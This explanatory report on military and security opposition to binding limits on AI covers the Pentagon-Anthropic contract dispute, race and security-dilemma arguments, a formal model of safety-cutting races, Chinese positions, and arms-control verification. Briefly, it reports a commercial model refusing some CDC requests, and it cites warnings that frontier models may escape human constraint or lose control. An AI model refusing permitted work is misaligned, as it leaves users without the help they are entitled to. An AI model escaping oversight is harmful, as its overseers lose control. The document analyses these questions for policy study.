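# Military and security pressure against binding limits on AI

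## What governments are asked to commit to, and who decides

States now use artificial intelligence (AI) to fight, spy and plan, and they are being asked to accept limits on it. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, asked the Pentagon to rule out using them for mass surveillance of Americans. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect* that the main gap in world rules is the lack of red lines against AI that people could not control or contain. Proposals for safety requirements on the most capable models come from the same worry.

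Military and intelligence agencies often resist such limits. They argue that a rival who kept going would win, that a rival who signed would cheat, and that outsiders have no right to decide how a country defends itself. Two terms from arms control recur in the debate. A security dilemma exists when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Outside safety advice, which is on the other side of the argument, is advice on AI risks from people outside the military chain of command, such as scientists, companies, auditors and the safety institutes that several governments set up from 2023.

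### From pledge to treaty

The value of a limit depends largely on who can withdraw it. A voluntary commitment is a pledge or policy that its maker can change or abandon without breaking the law. A binding commitment has legal force as a treaty, a statute or an enforceable contract term, and a government cannot drop it at will.

A public pledge is the weakest form of commitment. In November 2023 the US State Department issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. A year later 58 states had endorsed it, and any of them could withdraw immediately. Chesterman observes that most international agreement on AI is of this kind. In a 2024 United Nations count, only seven states had joined all seven leading initiatives, and a hundred had joined none. Domestic arrangements can be just as weak. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework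 for assessing the cyber capabilities of the most advanced models, and Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary.

An internal policy binds officials through the chain of command, and the official who issued it, or a superior, can replace it by signing a new one. The best-known example is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. One deputy defence secretary issued it in 2012 and another reissued it in 2023. A president can cancel presidential policy just as quickly. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the US military and intelligence agencies, cancelled the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject in a single sentence, less than two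 years after it was issued. NSPM-11 also ends with the usual clause that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

A contract term is legally binding only on the two parties and only while the contract runs. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual, as the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used its model. The buyer can also leave or demand new terms. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the military use an AI product for every purpose the law allows, regardless of the supplier's own rules. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance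 and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February the president ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology.

Congress can repeal a statute only by passing another, which takes majorities in both houses and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. Repeal is slow and often never happens, but laws on military AI can also expire. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, part of the yearly series of US laws that set defence policy, created a committee to prepare the Pentagon for far more capable AI, but the committee ceases to exist on 31 December 2027, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold's *The NDAA* (2026). An administration may also disregard a statute. In 2019 Congress required 120 days' notice before any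 US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The first Trump administration notified the other members in 2020 without observing that period, and Justice Department lawyers declared the requirement unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). The exit took effect six months after the notice, on 22 November (Rademaker, 2021).

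The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons take place under the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW, 1980), whose members decide by consensus. Each treaty sets its own terms for leaving. A state leaving the CCW must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it stays bound until the conflict is over.

Landmines allow a direct comparison between two of these forms, a treaty and an internal policy. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty requires six months' notice of withdrawal. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice between June and August 2025, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and that the three Baltic states were out by December. Ukraine could not follow them, because the treaty does not let a state leave during an armed conflict.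 It announced a "suspension" instead, which the other members refused to accept. The United States never joined the treaty. Its limits on mines were internal policy, and Hegseth rescinded them by memo on 2 December 2025. The treaty ensured half a year of warning, led to a public argument in Geneva and kept Ukraine bound, at least in law, while the US policy provided no such protection.

In the United States, however, a treaty is less secure than its place at the top of the scale suggests. A president needs the Senate's consent to join a treaty, but since the early twentieth century presidents have usually withdrawn from treaties on their own. Most legal scholars accept this where the treaty permits withdrawal and Congress has not forbidden it. Congress has forbidden unilateral withdrawal once, in 2023, for the treaty that founded NATO. Justice Department lawyers had asserted in 2020 that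 Congress has no power to do this, and no court has settled the question. A president may therefore find it easier to leave a treaty than to undo an ordinary statute. A treaty backed by a statute would probably be the most durable American commitment.

### Who decides in the United States

The president commands the armed forces, makes treaties with the Senate's consent, and signs or vetoes the NDAA. The president can also use memoranda such as NSPM-11 to set policy for both the military and the intelligence agencies without a vote.

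Below the president, the defence secretary runs the Pentagon, which since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War. The department approves its own weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, three senior officials must agree before formal development of an autonomous weapon starts, and three must agree again before troops receive it, but the deputy secretary can waive this review for "urgent military need". The secretary also controls the department's contracts, and in January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The secretary can also designate a supplier a supply-chain risk, which is a finding that the supplier endangers national security and shuts it out of certain government work. Two statutes provide for this designation. According to Lawfare, one covers Defense Department contracts and the other can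 reach all federal contracts.

Intelligence agencies buy and run their own AI systems. Under NSPM-11, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) help write the methods for testing national security AI. The memorandum also instructs the heads of these agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the new policy, but lets them grant exceptions of up to a year. Some of the rules are secret because the memorandum calls for a classified annex.

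Congress has the strongest formal power, because it can write a limit into law or cut off funding. The armed services committees of the House and Senate draft the NDAA, and so far they have mainly used it to obtain information. The Pentagon must tell the committees within 30 days when it changes Directive 3000.09 or waives its requirements, and must report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 also ordered a standard framework for assessing AI models, although, as Basumallik and colleagues point out, Congress set no threshold that a model must meet. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) therefore slightly overstated the gap when it said in April 2026 that Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models at all.

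Courts intervene late and somewhat reluctantly. They have so far dismissed every challenge to a president's withdrawal from a treaty, either because they considered it a question for the elected branches or because no challenger could show a personal injury. Anthropic had an obvious injury, and its two challenges to being designated a supply chain risk had opposite results. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the designation under the Pentagon's own statute was unlawful, in part because it punished the company for its public criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to see a national security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of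 Anthropic* (2026). He and Judge Neomi Rao had already questioned at the May hearing whether the court could second-guess Hegseth, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported. Both rulings concerned how the government may treat a supplier, not whether the military may use AI for autonomous killing or mass surveillance.

### The European Union and China

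The European Union can pass binding AI law for 27 countries, but its founding treaty leaves national security solely to each member state. Armies and intelligence services answer to national governments, which would have to agree to any common European limit on them. The EU's AI Act therefore contains a national security exemption, a clause that excludes military, defence or intelligence uses from a law or treaty.

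In China the armed forces answer to the Communist Party through its Central Military Commission. No court or legislature independent of the party could impose a limit on them or hold the leadership to one. The leadership could therefore make a commitment quickly if it wanted to, and abandon it just as quickly, with fewer public signs of either than in the American system.

### Why AI differs from most weapons technology

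Unlike missiles, which defence contractors build to government order, the most capable AI models come from a few companies whose products also serve the general public. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to four of them: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Writing alongside Michael Horowitz in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes the United States as a large customer for a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". Governments have power over markets, infrastructure and the firms themselves, but the companies decide what to build and with which safeguards.

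The models are also general-purpose, so one that drafts letters can also sort intercepted messages. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic later supplied versions for national security customers under looser terms, which permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. Using the same models for commercial and government work causes problems outside the military too. In 2025 the ordinary commercial model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners arranged a fix.

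This makes limits hard to draft. The Mine Ban Treaty covers a specific kind of object, whereas a ban on an AI technique would also restrict civilian products. Matthijs Maas, whose book on global AI governance Chesterman reviews, doubts such bans partly for this reason and prefers rules about what a system can do. The meaning of "weapon" is also shifting. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets is a weapon system in its own right, as is the drone that carries the explosive. On that view, a model sold for office work could become part of a weapon.

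A model's maker has its own knowledge of where the model fails. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company's proposed limits came from its understanding of how its models behave, including their failures, and were not a judgement on military operations. Because such a supplier both gives outside safety advice and is a party to the contract, the Pentagon could take a statement like this as a technical warning or as an attempt to give it orders.

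### Three kinds of opposition

Military opposition to limits on AI can mean three different things. First, officials may oppose the limit itself. The US government does not support a ban on autonomous weapons, and it argued in a 2018 white paper that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. If that is right, a ban would lead to more deaths, whatever its legal form.

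Officials may instead accept much of the content of proposed limits but oppose making them binding. The United States wrote the declaration that 58 states endorsed, and its own directive has required human judgment since 2012, yet it is among the governments reluctant to sign a treaty. At the CCW conference of November 2026, some states would not accept a mandate to "negotiate" an agreement on autonomous weapons, and delegates settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

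The objection may instead be to an outsider's power to enforce the limit. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that their concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" his department. NSPM-11 likewise forbids unlawful surveillance and, in the same section, requires that no company be able to disable a system the military depends on.

In practice these positions are hard to separate. The "any lawful use" clause moves the decision from the company to the law. Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, the clause also changes the content of the limit. An official who dislikes a limit also has good reason to attack the company proposing it, because the company is an easier target. A useful test is whether those who refuse a veto to a company would accept the same rule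 from Congress, and whether those who refuse a treaty would accept a statute. Evidence of military pressure needs to be sorted by whether the objection is to the limit itself or to its form or enforcer, because a refusal to obey a supplier is weak evidence of opposition to the limit.

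## The race argument: slowing down would let a rival win

The fear of losing a race counts against any limit that costs time, whoever imposes it. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Military advantage will go to the country that adopts AI first.
2. A rival, nowadays almost always China, is racing to be that country.
3. Safety measures cost time.
4. Delay is therefore more dangerous than whatever the safety measures would prevent.

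Pete Hegseth relied on all four in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He considered moving too slowly more dangerous for the Pentagon than "the risks of imperfect alignment". NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes him using almost the same words in a speech at SpaceX that month.

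Hegseth did not define "alignment." The natural reading is the one used in AI research, which is getting a system to pursue the goals its makers and users intend. But in the speech, the sentence follows a complaint about staffing and committee cycles, so he may partly have meant agreement among Pentagon offices. In either case, he put speed ahead of checking.

Others in Washington reason the same way. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025), collects more examples. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". That May, Senator Ted Cruz's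 committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", and supporters of a ten-year freeze on state AI laws warned that the United States would lose an arms race to China without it. OpenAI wrote to the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

In its strongest form, the argument can persuade even people who oppose an arms race. If the United States pauses and China does not, the pause protects nobody from Chinese systems and leaves American forces weaker against them. That weakness could tempt China to attack. Speed also matters in combat. Small drones have shortened the time between finding a target and hitting it, according to analysts cited by China Brief (2025), and an army that takes minutes to decide would do badly against one that takes seconds.

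Even so, Hegseth's conclusion depends on weighing the delay from testing against the harm from an accident, and he estimated neither. Someone who accepts that AI matters, that China is racing and that testing takes time could still prefer to test if the delay is a few weeks and an accident would be severe. Some of the limits in dispute would cause no delay. A rule against using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, for example, has no obvious effect on how fast the Pentagon can field a drone.

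The link between adopting first and winning is also weaker than the slogan suggests. Britain was the first country to use tanks in battle, in 1916, and France followed in 1917. In May 1940 the two allies had more tanks than Germany, but Germany had organised its tanks better and defeated France in six weeks. Participants in a debate at Harvard, summarised in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, similarly objected that current US policy "implicitly assumes that technological leadership automatically translates to military advantages". Hegseth partly anticipated this point, since his strategy measures how fast troops take up AI as well as how good the models are. But troops can take up a tool quickly without using it well, and testing is one way an army learns to use it well.

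### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) how states that want only to be safe can still end up in an arms race. A state that arms for defence cannot prove that it will never attack. Its neighbours have to plan for the worst, so they arm too, and the first state takes their build-up as proof that it was right to worry.

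Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. When attacking is easier, striking first is an advantage and any growth in a rival's forces is alarming. If attack also looks the same as defence, even peaceful states have good reason to arm quickly. A state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours when defence is both easier and recognisable.

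AI does badly on the second condition. A fortress cannot be used to invade a neighbour, but a model that finds weaknesses in its owner's networks can also find them in other networks, and software that recognises incoming drones can be adapted to recognise targets. Whether AI makes attack easier than defence overall is unsettled, which gives cautious planners a reason to assume that it does.

Public boasting makes the problem worse. The Pentagon promised to "extend our lead in military AI deployment" in its press release for Hegseth's strategy, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*. A Chinese planner who read that would have the same reason to hurry that Hegseth gave his own commanders.

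In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre argued that military spending on AI was too small a share of defence budgets to count as an arms race in the usual sense. He worried instead that each side, afraid of being second, would cut its testing short and deploy systems that fail.

The security dilemma counters the race argument only if the rival state would rather be secure than expand. A government bent on conquest may see restraint as weakness and become more aggressive. Much of the disagreement about AI and China is about which kind of state China is, a question that evidence about AI will not settle.

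### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of how teams racing to build the first very powerful AI might skimp on safety. They noted that the model also fits other races with a large prize for coming first.

Each of *n* teams has a capability that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team picks a safety level *s* between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means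 that capability matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. On the other side of the ledger, the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases its AI is now likelier to fail by ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain, *se*/μ, equals the cost, 1/*n*. Equilibrium safety is therefore

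*s* = μ/(*ne*), capped at 1.

With μ = 1, two teams and enmity *e* = 1, safety and the risk of disaster are both 1/2. If *e* falls to 0.5, safety rises to 1 and the risk falls to zero. With three teams and *e* = 1, the risk is 2/3.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
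|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities than when they know nothing, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it cuts its safety just far enough that the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to cut further. The winner's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, which is complete safety. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of only 0.2, so the danger is greatest when the race is close.

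In all of these equilibria, cutting safety exposes the teams to a risk of disaster without changing any team's chance of winning. Where teams know nothing, they all cut by the same amount, so each keeps its 1/*n* chance. In the other two cases the most capable team wins, as it would have if all had taken full precautions.

A race advocate can fairly reply that this compares everyone racing with everyone refraining, and that no government can choose for everyone. The model supports this reply. Take two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1 that know nothing about capabilities. If both choose complete safety, the race is worth 0.5 to each. At the equilibrium, it is worth 0.25. If one team chooses complete safety while the other stays at a safety level of 1/2, the careful team's chance of winning drops from one in two to one in eight, and the race is worth only 0.125 to it. Restraint by both sides is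 therefore the best of the three outcomes, but restraint by one side alone leaves that side worse off than at the equilibrium. An interview with the researcher Sihao Huang, published by 80,000 Hours, likewise describes the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma that each side enters because it cannot trust the other to hold back.

The race argument is therefore strong against one-sided limits and much weaker against mutual ones. Armstrong and colleagues likewise suggest building trust, merging projects, and making agreements that let teams leave the equilibrium. Whether two governments could verify such an agreement is a separate problem.

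The model assumes that precautions slow a team down, which is disputed, and it leaves out the benefit of precautions that make the product work better. An army gains little from being first with a weapon that hits its own side. The model also has a single finish line, whereas armed forces adopt hundreds of systems over decades and can catch up. It assumes that only the winner's AI can cause harm, that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, and that no team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues list other possible refinements, such as vague information, unequal enmity and a race that unfolds over time. The model explains why competition can raise the danger, but it cannot be used to estimate the danger of military AI because nobody knows what values of μ and *e* to use.

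### Is China racing?

China's armed forces are buying AI. The government's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and Chinese military writers treat "intelligentised" warfare as the next stage after the networked warfare of recent decades. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University, identified 343 contracts for AI-related equipment in public procurement records from 2020. It estimated that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on such systems, roughly what the Pentagon was spending at the time. A 2025 study from the same Georgetown centre examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024, and found that private companies and universities were winning work alongside the state-owned arms makers.

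These studies are better evidence than speeches, but secret contracts do not appear in public records, so the totals could be too low. Contracts also show what an army wants, and many purchases never become a working capability. A serious competitor would spend about as much as the Pentagon, but such spending does not show that China has dropped its own checks, which the argument for dropping American ones requires.

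Chinese companies are close behind the American leaders. Zhou Li's essay on the state of world AI, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026), reports that Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026, came fourth among 189 models in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. Zhou concludes that the gap with the United States is still narrowing. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, so it adds to the tools available to the Chinese military but gives it no exclusive access.

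It is less clear what the Chinese are racing towards. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, two more Georgetown analysts, found early evidence of a race. In *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (2021), they wrote that China's leaders were seeking a "first-mover advantage" through a state-backed plan to model human cognition. More recently, The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are* reported that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution finds it hard to call the contest a race, because the two countries have such different goals for AI. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, told the Cognitive Revolution podcast in *Chinese AI* that the Chinese AI community thinks less about superhuman systems and more about practical uses.

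That difference may be shrinking. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports that leaders of Chinese laboratories now talk openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The claim that China is not in this particular race was easier to defend in 2024 than it is now.

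China regulates AI more strictly than the race argument implies, but less strictly than some of the argument's Western critics suppose. On 3 November 2026 the national planning agency said it would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law, which the country still lacks, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Officials also plan safety standards that run from development to deployment, but AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no timetable in the reports. A Chinese safety framework already covered the risk of losing control of AI in 2024, and a 2025 version went into more detail, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). These measures may not apply to the armed forces, which answer to the party and would not have to follow a civilian statute.

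Beijing has its own version of the race argument. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) that Chinese officials have dismissed some Western warnings as "fearmongering" and see calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Matt Sheehan (2024) of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, wrote that safety had moved up Beijing's list of priorities but remained bound up with geopolitical competition.

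On 16 November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), roughly "How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance", signed 青原 (Qing Yuan). Qing Yuan warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also wrote that automated military command systems are shortening the time for decisions, and that an algorithm's misjudgement could quickly escalate a conflict.

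The essay calls for red lines and for AI to remain under human control at all times, and proposes long-term dialogue on restraining autonomous weapons. It blames unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs, and argues that the resulting distrust has stalled cooperation on military AI. It therefore suggests that governments begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Qing Yuan's objection to any country placing its own security above that of others is close to Jervis's account of how arms races start, except that Qing Yuan puts all the blame on one side.

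According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan calls the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The passage was not a slip, since the journal's website repeated it eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), an extract from the essay. But some readers take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and it does not ask China to slow down. A government that intended to race could publish the same essay to encourage its rivals to hesitate.

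The two presidents have since gone a little further. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Donald Trump said on 20 November that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's published record of the meeting gives little more detail. So far the agreement consists of remarks to reporters, but if the two countries act on it, it will be evidence against the idea that China would reject every limit.

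On balance, the claim that China is competing hard in military AI is well supported. But it is a guess that China would carry on even if the United States accepted limits, because nobody has yet made Beijing a detailed offer.

### Misjudged rivals

Governments have misjudged rivals before, and the best-documented case is the American overestimate of Soviet missiles. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Over the next year, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have as many as 500 of these missiles by the early 1960s. Politicians and journalists began to talk about a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

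The missile gap was in America's favour. US reconnaissance satellites began returning film in August 1960, and by September 1961 the official estimate of the Soviet force had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians have since put the number ready for use at about four. The Air Force, which stood to receive the money for more American missiles, had consistently given higher estimates than the Army and Navy. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters within weeks of taking office that there was no gap, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

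American estimates have also been far too low. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one eight weeks later, on 29 August 1949. In 1965 McNamara said publicly that Soviet leaders had given up trying to match the United States in numbers of missiles, but by about 1970 they had more intercontinental missiles than it did. An official who expected another overestimate because of the missile gap would have been badly wrong about the decade that followed.

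Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argue in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025), on the trap of nuclear analogies, that AI differs from nuclear technology in its properties and effects, and that treating the United States and China as a new pair of superpowers ignores everyone else. Their warning applies to proposals that copy nuclear treaties. It applies less to using the missile gap as a lesson about intelligence, because that error came from guessing what the other side had, and the temptation to guess is at least as strong with software.

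The missile gap is consistent with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information makes races more dangerous, even though better information in 1961 was reassuring. In their model, a leader who can see that it is far ahead has no need to cut corners, and satellite pictures showed that the United States was far ahead. If the pictures had shown an equal Soviet force, they would have been a reason to hurry. With AI, the published evidence points to a close contest, at least between companies, and close contests are the riskiest in the model.

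This is a problem for the Pentagon's version of the argument. Hegseth wrote that the United States must build on its lead over its adversaries. A large lead would leave time for some testing, and a small one is unlikely to last long even if the country drops safety measures. He could answer that the lead exists only because the country moves fast, but then the argument depends on how much each safeguard would slow the country down.

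### Does dropping the rules buy security?

Abiri questions the idea that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He does not dispute that nations compete or that AI matters to their security, but he asks whether the sacrifice would deliver what its supporters promise. He thinks the idea rests on three assumptions: that a lead gained through deregulation lasts, that regulation slows innovation, and that the speed gained is worth more to national security than the protection lost.

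Abiri disputes that the lead would last, citing the gap between the best American and Chinese models, which fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. If an advantage disappears within a year or so, a country that repeals its safeguards to obtain it has traded something permanent for something brief. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from a leaderboard on which members of the public vote for the chatbot answer they prefer. A small gap there is little guide to the gap in drones, intelligence analysis or how well an army uses either. Later developments give Abiri's general point better support, since Chinese models have stayed within months of the American ones.

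On innovation, Abiri reports that companies find well-designed rules can streamline their work, and that uncertainty about who is liable discourages investment. He also compares AI to the car industry, where he thinks environmental standards helped create Tesla and BYD. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, and one review he cites found that its effects on competitiveness were generally small. That is evidence against the claim that regulation is ruinous, but it doesn't show how long a safety review delays a military AI system. In a race measured in months, a small effect could matter.

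His third reply is that deregulation makes a country less secure even if it speeds up AI development. In the near term, it leaves the public more exposed to cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation. Later, he argues, powerful models could help small groups make biological weapons, and competition could push governments to deploy systems they cannot control. Because rivals reason the same way, each country that deregulates to get ahead increases the danger for all of them. Abiri calls the result "mutually assured deregulation," after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

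Defenders of the race argument can reasonably reply that it doesn't depend on gaining a lasting lead. A country that fears falling behind is trying to avoid a lasting deficit, and if rivals catch up within months, it has to keep advancing just to stay level. Fast diffusion also weakens the case for national rules. If a dangerous capability will soon be available in a Chinese model that anyone can download, an American law against building it protects Americans less than lawmakers hope. If AI begins to speed up AI research, a lead of a few months might also grow instead of shrinking. Abiri's evidence about how quickly gaps have closed comes from before that was a realistic possibility.

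This answer refutes the idea that speed is pointless. It supports keeping pace with China and opposing limits that would stop the United States from doing so while leaving China free. It gives much less support to removing safeguards that take little time or that chiefly protect a country from its own systems. An American testing rule, for example, still protects American troops from American weapons that fail, regardless of what anyone in China downloads. The possibility of AI speeding up its own development makes both coming second and losing control of AI more dangerous.

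Abiri adds that the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it suits powerful interests, since companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story. That may explain why people repeat the argument, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is right. The Air Force had an interest in the claim of a missile gap, for example, but it took photographs to disprove the claim.

### Does race talk change minds?

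If talk of a race strongly changed public opinion, it would have political effects whether or not the claims behind it were true. The experimental evidence is thin, and it suggests a smaller effect than either side assumes. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, describes a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults in which randomly chosen groups saw different messages about an arms race with China. One message was nationalist, another described the dangers of racing and a third appealed to common humanity. The researchers then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid an arms race.

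The messages did little overall to change people's preferences, although those who had read about the dangers of racing favoured cooperation over investment. The other groups supported both about equally. People who agreed with one policy were hardly more likely to reject the other. Many respondents apparently thought a country could arm and negotiate at the same time, as the United States did for much of the Cold War.

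That survey predates ChatGPT, and reading a single paragraph on a screen is very different from hearing years of speeches. Still, a 2025 Gallup poll, taken after the race had become a regular theme in American politics, found no sign that the public had accepted the trade-off that Hegseth describes. Eighty per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and nine per cent preferred to develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules. The question did not mention China or the armed forces, and support for the rules might well be lower if it had. These surveys also do not cover the officials and legislators who make the decisions, and nobody has run the experiment on them. They hear the argument far more often than the public does, frequently in classified briefings.

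## The verification argument: rivals could cheat, and inspections would expose secrets

Mutual restraint answers the race argument only if each side can tell whether the other is complying. Opponents of AI treaties doubt that this is possible. Without checks, they say, a government could sign a treaty, carry on the restricted work in secret and gain on everyone who complies. Checks strong enough to catch such cheating would bring foreign inspectors into laboratories, data centres and military bases, where they could learn things that weaken the country they are inspecting.

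The verification argument applies only to limits whose value depends on a rival keeping them too. A domestic ban on mass surveillance, for example, needs no foreign inspectors. But verification is a real problem for treaties on weapons or the most powerful AI models, and arms-control negotiators have struggled with it for a century.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why states keep paying for arms races when an agreed limit would leave both sides better off. It argues that fear of cheating, the usual explanation, is incomplete because a government can prove that it is complying by letting the other side inspect.

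In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm and another monitors it. The first state complies with an agreement only if the second is likely enough to catch it cheating, so a deal requires a minimum level of monitoring. But monitoring also reveals the first state's weaknesses. Above a certain level, the second state would rather use that knowledge to attack or to arm than keep the agreement, so there is also a maximum. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results also hold when both states can arm.

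On this theory, the obstacle to an agreement is the additional information a state reveals when it lets rivals monitor its compliance. If monitoring revealed only whether the state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. A rival would see any violation at once and could respond as it would have without a treaty, so signing would leave it no worse off.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that cheating gains a state 10 if nobody sees it and costs 30 if someone does. If inspectors catch cheating with probability *p*, the expected gain from it is

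10(1 − *p*) − 30*p* = 10 − 40*p*,

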